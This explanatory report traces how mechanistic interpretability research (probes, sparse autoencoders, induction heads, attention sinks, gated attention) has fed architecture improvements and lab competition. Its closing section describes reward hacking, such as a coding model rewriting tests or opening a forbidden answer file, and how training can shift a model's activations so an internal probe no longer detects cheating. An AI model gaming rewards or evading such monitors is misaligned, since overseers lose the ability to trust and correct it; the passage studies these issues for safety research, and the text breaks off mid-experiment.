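# How mechanistic interpretability can speed up AI capabilities, and what that means for labs in a race

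## What interpretability tools do and why they have two uses

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained neural network, to explain the network's behaviour in terms of its parts. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers choose a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, and any rules it has learned are somewhere in those weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

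Many researchers want to close that gap for the sake of safety. A model that behaves well in tests may behave badly later, and its outputs alone may not show that it will. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah, whose work on image models helped found the field, put auditing first among the benefits he expected. In an audit, the developer inspects what the model has learned before releasing it and, if it has learned the wrong thing, discards it and tries again.

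The same knowledge is useful to a developer who only wants a better product. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) says that models people do not understand are "harder to use, harder to improve, and riskier to rely on". That sentence combines concerns about safety with concerns about capabilities, meaning what a model can do and how cheaply and reliably it does it, whatever its goals.

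### Activations, features and circuits

A small network might read a passage and report whether it is in French. It receives the passage as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Each layer changes the list, and the network converts the final result into an answer. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, the list at any layer equals the starting list plus everything the layers so far have added to it. Barez and colleagues count this additive structure among the reasons transformers suit mechanistic analysis.

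Anyone who has a model's weights can print out its activations, but interpreting them is harder. The French detector has to register accented letters, or short words such as "le" and "est", somewhere in its activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents a recognisable concept of this kind. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predict the concept, and that changing the feature change the behaviour associated with the concept. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead define features as the smallest independent units of a network's representations, whether or not people have a name for them. The difference hardly matters for a French detector, but it may matter a good deal for a very capable model, which could rely on concepts that no human has words for.

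Most neurons, each a single number in the list, carry more than one feature. The neuron that responds to French articles may also respond to recipes. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own overlapping combination of neurons. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* illustrates this with a space of three dimensions, which has room for only three perpendicular directions. To store a fourth feature there, a network must let some directions overlap, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

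Bereska and Gavves note that superposition also makes training more efficient, because it lets a model hold more concepts for a given amount of computing. A developer who trained a model to avoid superposition, so that it was easier to understand, might therefore make it perform worse.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. In the French detector, a feature for accents and a feature for articles might both feed into a third feature for "French", which drives the answer. Researchers test a proposed circuit by suppressing one part and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. The best-known circuit in language models consists of induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. They find a previous occurrence of the current word and make the model more likely to output whatever followed it.

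### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. Suppose the French detector has only three neurons at some layer. Their average activations are (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) over many French texts and (0.2, 0.1, 0.0) over many English texts. Subtracting the English average from the French gives a direction, (0.6, 0.0, 0.4). To score a new text, the researcher multiplies its activations by this direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The French average scores 0.64 and the English average 0.12, so a sensible cut-off is the midpoint, 0.38. A text with activations (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) scores 0.54, so the probe classifies it as French. The same procedure works on a chatbot, even if nobody has asked it about language.

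A 2026 guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls this "the dumbest possible technique" but still counts it as a workhorse. Its simplicity has drawbacks. A probe inherits the biases of the examples used to build it. If all the French texts were newspaper articles, it may partly detect newspaper writing. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to intervene.

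Probes require the researcher to know beforehand which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder drops that requirement. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. It expands the activations *x* into a much longer list *h*, and from *h* it rebuilds an approximate copy *x̂*. In a common form, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

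where the first term penalises errors in the copy, the second penalises activity in the long list, and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty on activity pushes most entries of *h* to zero, and the researcher then looks at which texts switch on each of the remaining ones. One entry might respond to French, another to French quotations inside English prose.

Because of the sparsity penalty, the autoencoder's copy of its input always loses something. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of Stanford notes, explains that without the penalty, the autoencoder could learn to pass its input straight through, which would be accurate but explain nothing. The dictionary of features is also not unique. Astral Codex Ten recounts how different teams mapped the same model and reported different results, and how features that seemed clear turned out to be vague. It also reports that attempts in 2024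 and 2025 to use the maps, for instance in lie detection, generally failed to beat simpler methods.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations along a chosen direction. If an English text sits exactly at the English average, (0.2, 0.1, 0.0), adding the direction from the probe moves it to the French average, (0.8, 0.1, 0.4), and the later layers will tend to treat the text as French. In a chatbot, a similar change might produce replies in French. Barez and colleagues illustrate the standard method with a model that gives up correct answers when the user objects. Researchers collect pairs of texts, one in which the model keeps to its assessment and one in which it gives in. They average the difference in activations at one layer, then add that difference to the model's activations while it writes. This kind of steering often works less well on inputs that differ from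 the texts used to find the direction.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | A safety use | A capability use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, and example texts with labels | A score for one concept, such as "French" | Raise an alarm when activations suggest deception | Sort training text at very low cost |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large store of activations, without labels | A dictionary of features and a reading of which are active | Search a model for unwanted concepts before release | Find the concepts behind frequent errors and choose training data to correct them |
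| Circuit analysis | A model and a behaviour to explain | A map of the parts that produce the behaviour | Check whether a refusal depends on the danger of a request or on its wording | Build a useful mechanism into a new design |
| Steering | A direction in the activations and a running model | The same model with altered behaviour | Make a model less inclined to flatter its user | Adjust language, style or skill without retraining |

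The capability column lists what a developer could try, without yet showing how much anyone has gained. An example shows why the two columns often appear together. Suppose circuit analysis shows that the French detector relies heavily on guillemets, the angled quotation marks used in French print. English text with guillemets would then pass as French, which an auditor would see as a hidden flaw and an engineer as a cause of errors. Both would want the same repair, probably more varied training examples, and it would make the detector more trustworthy and more accurate.

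### Two senses of dual use

In this report, "dual use" means that the same tool or finding helps developers make models both safer and more capable, even if nobody has bad intentions. Surveys of the field mostly apply the phrase to the risk that an attacker could use knowledge of a model's internals to get past its safeguards.

Writers on safety differ in how much attention they give the developers' case. Bereska and Gavves treat faster capability progress as a danger separate from misuse, as do Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model Safety*. Barez and colleagues, writing later and at greater length, sort the risks of interpretability into false confidence, failure in deployment, exploitation by attackers and the diversion of resources from other work, but do not list faster capability progress.

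A capability externality is a gain in capabilities that follows from research done for safety. The more accurate French detector is a small example, if the auditor paid for the analysis. The alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a model safe. Developers are in a race when they gain from being first or best and so are tempted to spend less on safety.

These ideas conflict. A developer that accepts a high alignment tax falls behind in a race, so some safety researchers hope for a negative tax, where the safer method also produces the better model and developers adopt it without regulation. But a negative tax is a capability externality, because interpretability would spread this way by making developers' models stronger.

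### How the worry became public

Bereska and Gavves judge that interpretability historically had little effect on capabilities, and for years few people saw a problem. The earliest warning they cite, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, dates from 2022. That year, researchers published a detailed account of induction heads, and another group soon drew on it for H3, a new language-model architecture. A commenter under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recalls that safety researchers on Twitter took H3 to be a capability advance that came out of interpretability, and that their concern helped set off the 2023 debate on whether the field should publish its results.

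The most quoted statement of the worry is Nate Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), from that spring. Soares supported interpretability research and guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected the field to stumble on serious capability improvements before it understood models well enough to make a strategic difference to safety. NicholasKross returned to the subject in May in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* (2023).

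Soares's readers disagreed about the evidence. One knew of no track record of interpretability leading to improvements of any kind, but granted that a tool for debugging models would be useful for nearly everything. Another had long doubted the worry, having seen only two language-model papers that supported it, both from one lab, but thought that might change. This reader reasoned that most advances had come from tinkering with designs to see what worked, but that each trial costs more as models grow, so researchers may turn to interpretability for hints about which trials are worth the money.

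People disagree about whether knowledge that helps align a network can be separated from knowledge that helps improve its performance. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, argued that it is "all one tech tree", meaning that whatever helps people align a network also helps them improve it to roughly the same degree, and tools too weak for one are too weak for the other. Another replied that most machine-learning research yields no performance gains even when people are looking for them, so work with a different aim is unlikely to yield many by accident. The second view fits the record up to 2023 better, but it is less reassuring about tools that work well, which safety researchers are trying to build.

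By 2024 the worry had appeared in surveys, though some of their evidence is weak. Shi and colleagues say that recent interpretability research has sped up AI development. They cite scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data, and chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps. Neither discovery required looking inside a model. Bereska and Gavves also list scaling laws, but their other examples are relevant to mechanistic interpretability. These include designs inspired by induction heads and efficiency gains inspired by a technique for reading a model's provisional answer at intermediate layers.

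### From a finding to a public claim

Interpretability can contribute to a race between AI companies only if a finding about a model's internals leads to an improvement, the improvement gives one company a private advantage, and that advantage changes what its rivals do. Meanwhile, the company makes a public claim about why it does the research. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, and any of them may not happen.

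Findings can be wrong or partial. Barez and colleagues describe the case of small networks trained on group operations, a topic in algebra. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. Correct findings can also be useless in practice, because knowing where a computation happens does not guarantee control over it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts calls on the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement.

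An improvement gives a company an advantage only if rivals lack it for a while. If a company publishes the guillemet problem and its fix, every maker of French detectors benefits, and the industry moves faster without anyone getting further ahead. Interpretability can also give a company an advantage without raising its model's test scores. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pointed to assessments where the law requires decisions to be explainable. A company that could explain its model's decisions might be able to sell where competitors cannot.

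Rivals who see a competitor pull ahead may rush and cut back on their own safety work. They may also copy the tools, which would spread some of the safety benefit along with the capability. Bereska and Gavves suggest that interpretability could ease competitive pressure by giving companies solid evidence of dangers they now dispute.

The public claim differs from the other links because it concerns honesty as well as cause and effect. A company may sincerely fund interpretability for safety and still profit from it in ways it never mentions. Critics call work "safetywashing" when a company presents it as safety work but it mainly advances capabilities or the company's reputation. Whether the word fits depends on what the company's researchers found, what the company did with the findings, and how much of that it told the public.

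## Using findings about model internals to design architectures

A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of what layers it has and what arithmetic each layer performs. A developer who finds a better architecture can use it in every later model, so a finding about model internals that leads to one could greatly improve capabilities.

Researchers credit two findings about transformers with changes to architecture. In 2022 a team at Anthropic, which presented its work as safety research, described induction heads in language models. In 2023 a team working on efficiency described attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of a model's attention although they carry little information. This credit needs checking, because it may be that nobody would have built the design without the finding, that the finding only suggested where to look and other routes led to the same place, or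 that engineers found the design by trial and used the finding afterwards to explain why it worked. Even a design that depends on a finding matters little if its advantage disappears in large models.

### How an induction head works

Both findings concern attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

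Suppose the text so far is A B C D A, where each letter stands for a token. An induction head makes B the likely next token, which takes two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer attends to the immediately preceding token and copies information about it forward. The activations at the second position then record a B with an A before it, those at the third record a C with a B before it, and so on. The head in the later layer forms a query from the final A and compares it with these records of preceding tokens. Only the second position has a record of a preceding A, so nearly all the weight goes there. The head copies B into its output, which makes B more likely as the next token.

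*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training to see when this mechanism appeared. In models with at least two layers, it formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, which here means using earlier text to predict later text. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, they became better at completing "Dursley", a name that occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

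When the team removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, the models lost almost all of their in-context learning. The team did not repeat these removals on its largest models, where the evidence is correlational. Later theory has strengthened the account of small models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a minimal task and a modified two-layer transformer, and found that only three dimensions of the space of possible weights accounted for the emergence of the induction head.

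Olsson's team also changed the architecture. A one-layer transformer cannot form an induction head, because it has no earlier layer in which to record the preceding token. The researchers therefore built that step into the network, by blending each token's key with the key of the token before it:

*k*′ⱼ = σ(α)*k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α))*k*ⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. The researchers made the change to test their explanation and did not offer it as an improvement. Still, the finding clearly led to the design, since they derived the change from the mechanism and its effect matched the prediction from that mechanism.

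### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with *n*², where *n* is the number of tokens. Designs whose computation grows with *n* log *n* need much less when *n* is large. At 1,000 tokens, *n*² is about 100 times *n* log₂ *n*, and at 100,000 tokens it is about 6,000 times as large. These ratios leave out constant factors, which in practice favour attention on short texts.

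State space models are one family of cheaper designs. Such a layer does not look back at earlier tokens. It keeps a running summary, called the state, and updates it at each token:

*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ
*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

where *u* is the input, *x* the state and *y* the output, and the four matrices come from training. Because the rule is the same at every position, a computer can process a whole text at once with a fast Fourier transform, which gives the *n* log *n* cost. By 2022 these models did well on audio and time series but worse than transformers on language.

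In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used the work on induction heads to find out what existing state space models lacked. They trained two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, the model reads about 30 tokens and has to recall whichever token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". The existing state space models did poorly on both tasks. The researchers concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember the token after a particular event and to compare tokens across the text, and they designed a layer called H3 to do both.

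H3 combines two state space models with multiplication. The first remembers the last few tokens. Multiplying its output by the current value lets that value through only if the right key came just before it. The second state space model stores the values that get through, and a final multiplication releases them when the key appears again. In the example, "2" is stored because "a" preceded it, and is released at the next "a". The order of operations resembles that of an induction head, which first records what preceded each token and then matches that record against the current token.

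The team then trained 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters on web text and measured their perplexity (lower is better). A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The team also tried hybrids in which two of the 12 layers used ordinary attention.

| Layer type | Induction-head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity of hybrid |
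|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | not applicable |

Without attention layers, H3 finished 0.4 points behind the transformer, while the older designs were 3.4 and 4.3 points behind. The hybrid results support the finding less strongly. The H3 hybrid beat the transformer by 1 point, but the Gated State Spaces hybrid beat it by 0.8, even though Gated State Spaces alone had failed the induction-head task almost completely. When a model already had two attention layers for recall, using a layer designed for recall improved the result by only 0.2 points.

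Fu and colleagues also trained larger hybrids, with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a standard text dataset, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. The 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 and removed attention entirely. Hyena alternates between long convolutions, which mix each token with all earlier ones according to a learned pattern, and multiplication by functions of the input. The researchers chose among versions of the design using a longer list of artificial tasks, including counting and arithmetic, and made recall harder by lengthening the texts. On recall over 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena scored 97.2%, while H3 scored 0.6%. A two-layer transformer scored 32.4%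 at 30,000 tokens, probably because such a small model is hard to train on long texts. Attention can solve the task in principle.

On the Pile, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2 after 15 billion tokens, against 9.1 for a GPT-style transformer of the same size, and used about 18% less computation. The saving was negligible at the smaller size the team tested. Less computation also didn't always make Hyena faster. It overtook ordinary attention at sequence lengths of about 2,000 tokens, but overtook FlashAttention, a highly optimised version, only between 4,000 and 8,000. At 64,000 tokens it was 100 times as fast.

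Research on induction heads inspired both designs, in that Fu's and Poli's teams say they drew their tasks from it, but it is harder to argue that the designs depended on it. Researchers already had a reason to replace attention, which takes a lot of compute, and several replacements existed before H3, including the state space models that Fu's team started from. Associative recall was not new either. Fu's team cites a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others on "fast weights", an older kind of short-term memory for networks. Researchers can also score a model on recall without looking inside it.

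The study of internals gave researchers a reason to think that these small tasks mattered for language. Poli and colleagues found that, at a fixed length, designs ranked in the same order on their tasks as they did by perplexity on the Pile. Because such tasks take little compute, a developer can use them to discard weak designs before paying for a large training run. In the 2023 debate, one reader of Nate Soares had expected interpretability to help in this way, by giving developers hints about which trials are worth the money.

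### What later hybrids kept

Several developers now build language models that combine recurrent layers, which need less compute, with a few attention layers. The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba are a prominent example. *dQwen3.5* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as having three recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet layers, for every attention layer, so the 9-billion-parameter version has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. Like a state space model, a Gated DeltaNet layer compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state, but it can also erase a particular stored association before writing a new one.

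The gain from this mixture seems real. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a hybrid with the same three-to-one ratio beat a full-attention transformer on eight of nine selected benchmarks. According to the report, the comparison does not show which component caused the improvement.

These models still have parts that do some of what H3 was designed to do. Before the recurrent step, Gated DeltaNet passes its queries, keys and values through short convolutions, which blend each token's numbers with those of the few tokens before it. The convolution on the keys is a more flexible version of the smeared key that Olsson's team built into its one-layer models. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) adds attention over a short window to handle "short shifts, comparisons, and local retrieval", which are similar to the abilities that Fu's team found missing in state space models.

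However, a design that resembles an interpretability finding may not have come from it. Convolutions over neighbouring tokens are an old, generic technique, and the Qwen3.8-Next report relates its recurrent layer to fast-weight memories, an idea that did not develop from work on induction heads. The common explanation for why hybrids work is also unsettled. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) describes it as established that the few attention layers handle exact retrieval over long distances, but its measurements show that those layers give a larger share of their attention to recent tokens than attention layers in ordinary transformers do.

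The hybrid idea has therefore lasted, but the Qwen models use neither H3 nor Hyena as their recurrent layer. Judging by Fu's own figures, one reason may be that a recurrent layer doesn't need to be nearly as good at recall when the model keeps some attention, so developers can choose it for other qualities.

### Why attention sinks form

Attention sinks follow from the arithmetic of softmax. The weights come from the formula

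wᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*. Because the weights must sum to one, a head has no way to ignore all the tokens at once. Suppose a head detects quotations, and the current text contains none. If it gives three tokens a score of −3 each, every token still receives a weight of one third, exactly as if the scores had all been 0. The head then adds an average of irrelevant values to the model's activations.

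During training, the model learns to get around this by giving the same token a high score whenever no token is relevant to the head, which leaves the others with almost no weight. If that token scores 4 and the other three score 0, it gets about 95% of the weight. It then adds nearly the same amount to the output whatever the text, so later layers can adjust for it. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes this sink as an implicit bias, a constant that the model has learned to add.

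The sink is usually the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is because a language model reads from left to right, which makes the first token the only one available to every other token. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) supports this explanation with small attention networks, in which sinks formed on the first token even when the training sequences gave no position special importance. Individual models may also have their own mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces much of that model's sink to a constant the model adds to its queries, and setting the constant to zero greatly weakened the sink.

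### Keeping the first four tokens

Xiao and colleagues encountered the attention sink when a method for saving memory failed. A chatbot stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them, and this store becomes very large in a long conversation. To limit its size, the researchers kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. When they tried this with Llama-2-13B, a model from Meta, perplexity on a long book rose to 5,158, which means the model predicted the text very poorly.

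Keeping the first four tokens along with the most recent 1,020 reduced perplexity to 5.40. The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. Discarding the first tokens had removed the positions where heads placed excess attention weight, so softmax spread that weight over tokens that should not have received it.

The resulting method, StreamingLLM, let existing models process texts of up to 4 million tokens without retraining. It ran up to 22.2 times as fast as the only workable alternative, which recomputed the recent tokens at every step. StreamingLLM discards everything between the first four tokens and the recent window, so it does not let a model remember more. Xiao's team found the method by plotting attention patterns and asking why the first tokens mattered, though someone might also have discovered it by trying different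 ways of trimming the store.

Others have since extended the method. *StreamingVLM* (2025) keeps early text alongside a moving window to process endless video. *Metronome* (2026) builds the same combination into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. This involved rewriting part of vLLM, because its fast attention routine for moving windows could not also keep the first tokens.

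Xiao's team went on to ask what would happen if a model had a proper sink from the beginning. They trained three small models of 160 million parameters. The ordinary one needed several early tokens to work well with a moving window. A second model, with one extra learned token at the start of every training text, needed only that token. In the third, the team replaced softmax with a version that Evan Miller had proposed earlier in 2023, known as softmax-off-by-one:

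wᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ))

The added 1 lets the weights sum to less than one. In the example with three scores of −3, the tokens together now receive about 13% of the weight, and the rest is not assigned to any token. The third model still relied partly on other early tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) provides further evidence that an artificial sink can replace the natural one. In that paper, a version of GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head moved most of its attention onto them.

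### Learned sinks in production models

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that use this idea. Their weights are freely available, and the larger model has 117 billion parameters. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has a learned number in the denominator of softmax, where Miller had put a fixed 1. The card compares this to off-by-one attention and attention sinks, cites work on both, and says it lets a head pay no attention to any token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share of attention the sink receives and does not scale up the other weights to compensate.

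*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, described the same design five months later. Most of MiMo-V2-Flash's efficiency gains come from layers that attend only to a short window. Earlier developers had found that using such layers heavily harmed performance. The MiMo team found that learned sinks "dramatically enhance" models with these layers, which then matched or beat versions with full attention in every layer. The team says the theory behind sinks remains unsettled.

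The Chinese company MiniMax tested a learned sink like the one in gpt-oss, but *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports no clear or consistent improvement. In some heads the learned sink took most of the unwanted weight, but in others the first token still served as the sink. MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final design.

These results may be compatible. In gpt-oss, half of the layers use a window of 128 tokens, so heads in those layers soon can't attend to the first token, where they would otherwise put unwanted weight. A learned sink solves that problem. Heads that can still attend to the first token already have a sink, so a second one adds little. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that attention to the first token rose and fell between layers in gpt-oss. The paper suggests that layers with full attention still use that token because the learned sink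 has no value vector and so can't supply a constant. If so, the learned sink is mainly a way to make windowed attention usable, which saves compute.

Findings about model internals led to the design of learned sinks, though not all of those findings were Xiao's. According to Xiao, Miller's proposal grew out of a separate observation that a few extreme activations made models hard to compress. Two groups of engineers examined activations for different reasons and arrived at nearly the same fix. OpenAI might well have reached its design through Miller's proposal even without StreamingLLM, but it is hard to see where the idea would have come from if nobody had looked at activations or attention patterns.

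### Gated attention and the order of discovery

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, the Qwen team (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplied the output of each attention head by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. When a head has nothing to contribute, its gate can be close to 0, which removes most of the head's output and makes its attention weights irrelevant. The team compared more than 30 variants, in models of up to 15 billion parameters trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens.

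The best gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8, while slowing the model by less than 2%. Training also became more stable, and the gated model trained successfully at one high learning rate where the ordinary model failed. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

According to the paper, the team discovered the effect on sinks while studying why its gate worked, and had not set out to remove them. Gates date back to the recurrent networks of the 1990s, and the team began by noticing that earlier attention designs with gates kept their advantage even after the component that was supposed to explain it was removed. It then tried gates at five places in the attention layer, and studied why the best one worked only after finding it.

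The team's variants also make it possible to ask how much of the gain depended on removing the sink.

| Variant (15-billion-parameter model) | Perplexity | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Separate gate on each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One gate shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values instead | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Gate that cannot close below one half | 5.900 | 45.1% |

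The shared gate achieved about 85% of the best improvement in perplexity while leaving a strong sink in place, and the gate that could not close achieved nearly half with the sink almost unchanged. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than reducing the sink. Qiu and colleagues suggest it came from the extra nonlinearity that a gate adds between two steps that would otherwise be equivalent to one.

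Removing the sink may matter more for long texts. When the researchers extended their models' context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens without retraining, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long-text tasks and the ordinary one scored 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt badly to the extension but say they have no rigorous explanation.

In 2023, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues used gates to help attention heads "do nothing", aiming to remove extreme activations and make models easier to compress. Qiu's team at Qwen calls this the closest work to its own. By its own account, the team arrived at gated attention by trying many gates, and interpretability mostly explained the gain afterwards. But a designer could have reached gated attention by reasoning from Bondarenko's analysis of model internals.

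### Chan's 2023 judgement

H3 alarmed some safety researchers. Lawrence Chan, who had co-written the post on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability, responded to them in 2023. He knew of other papers that credited interpretability with an advance in capabilities, but as far as he knew, none had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or led to a real advance, least of all one that persisted as models grew. He appealed to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that build in human insight. Chan did not think this settled the matter. He argued that so few advances of any kind last that each case gives little evidence, and that a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

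He has so far been right about H3. Developers did turn to hybrids, but with other recurrent layers, and the benefit of designing for recall had already shrunk to 0.2 points in the first hybrids that Fu's team trained. But his judgement no longer holds in general. OpenAI and Xiaomi both adopted learned sinks and cited the research behind them, and gpt-oss-120b came close to OpenAI's commercial model o4-mini on several tests. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts, counts the study of sinks among the analyses that led to fundamental improvements.

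The size of this exception is uncertain. Xiaomi reports a large benefit, MiniMax found none, and OpenAI's description of the architecture doesn't compare versions with and without the sink. Many models still use the ordinary kind of sink. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured ten models that process both images and text. In most of those that use full attention in every layer, 62% to 77% of the attention from the user's question went to a single sink token. In Google's Gemma 4, which has only seven or eight full-attention layers, the share was 10% to 22%.

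Xiao and colleagues, at universities, Meta and NVIDIA, set out to make chatbots cheaper and succeeded. Their work shows that understanding a model's internals can lead to a lasting improvement in architecture, but it is not a capability externality, because nobody did it for safety. Induction heads did come out of safety research and inspired new architectures within a year, but none of the 2025 and 2026 models described here clearly owes its performance to them.

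## Using internal signals to train and edit models

Developers can use knowledge of a model's internals to choose an architecture before training starts. They can also use it during training, by reading the model's activations to decide how training adjusts the weights.

Internal signals can add to ordinary training because ordinary training signals seldom show how a model reached its answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. If a coding model is rewarded whenever the tests pass, it can get the same reward by rewriting the tests as by repairing the program. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. Two attempts with the same result may still differ in their activations, and a probe can detect that difference.

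### Subtracting a probe's score from the reward

In the simplest version, a probe scores each attempt for an unwanted concept, such as cheating, and the developer subtracts that score from the reward:

R = task reward − λ × probe score

where λ sets the size of the penalty. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that cheating succeeds 95% of the time and gets an average probe score of 0.9, while honest work succeeds 60% of the time and scores 0.05. If success is worth 1, cheating earns 0.95 − 0.9λ on average and honest work earns 0.60 − 0.05λ. Without a penalty, cheating is ahead by 0.35. Each unit of λ costs cheating 0.85 more than it costs honest work, so honest work pays once λ exceeds 0.35 / 0.85, or about 0.41. At λ = 1, honest work earns 0.55 and cheating only 0.05.

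This calculation assumes that the probe still reads 0.9 when the model cheats. But training changes the weights, and with them the activations. If the model's representation of cheating shifts so that the probe reads only 0.2, cheating earns 0.75 at λ = 1, which is again more than honest work earns. The developer could raise λ above 2.3, but that would also increase the penalty on any honest attempt that the probe scores highly by mistake. If the reading for cheating fell to 0.05, the same as for honest work, no value of λ would help.

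The way the score enters the update determines how strongly training pushes on the reading. With a detached score, the developer treats the score as a fixed mark on a finished attempt, so training makes low-scoring attempts more likely but does not calculate how the weights produced the score. With an attached score, training also calculates how each weight affected the reading and changes the weights to lower it for that same attempt. In the example, a detached score mainly makes cheating rarer, while an attached score also lowers the 0.9 directly. A developer can also give the text of each attempt to a separate, frozen model, which training cannot change, and probe that model's activations.

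In February 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published *Features as Rewards*, which describes a method of this kind for reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The show notes for *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with two Goodfire researchers, call that work a proof of concept. Goodfire's next study was much broader.

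### Number puzzles with a forbidden answer file

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) compared several ways of training on internal signals. In one experiment, Alibaba's hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B worked on number puzzles in which it opened a file of numbers and combined them with arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target and told the model not to open a second file, which gave the target itself. The model could earn full marks honestly by learning from practice that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

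The researchers built a probe for layer 19 from the untrained model's permitted and prohibited requests to open files. They also tried a direction computed from honest and cheating solutions to ordinary programming tasks. They scored each attempt by its highest reading, standardised that score across the 32 attempts at the same puzzle, and subtracted 0.4 times the result from the attempt's reward.

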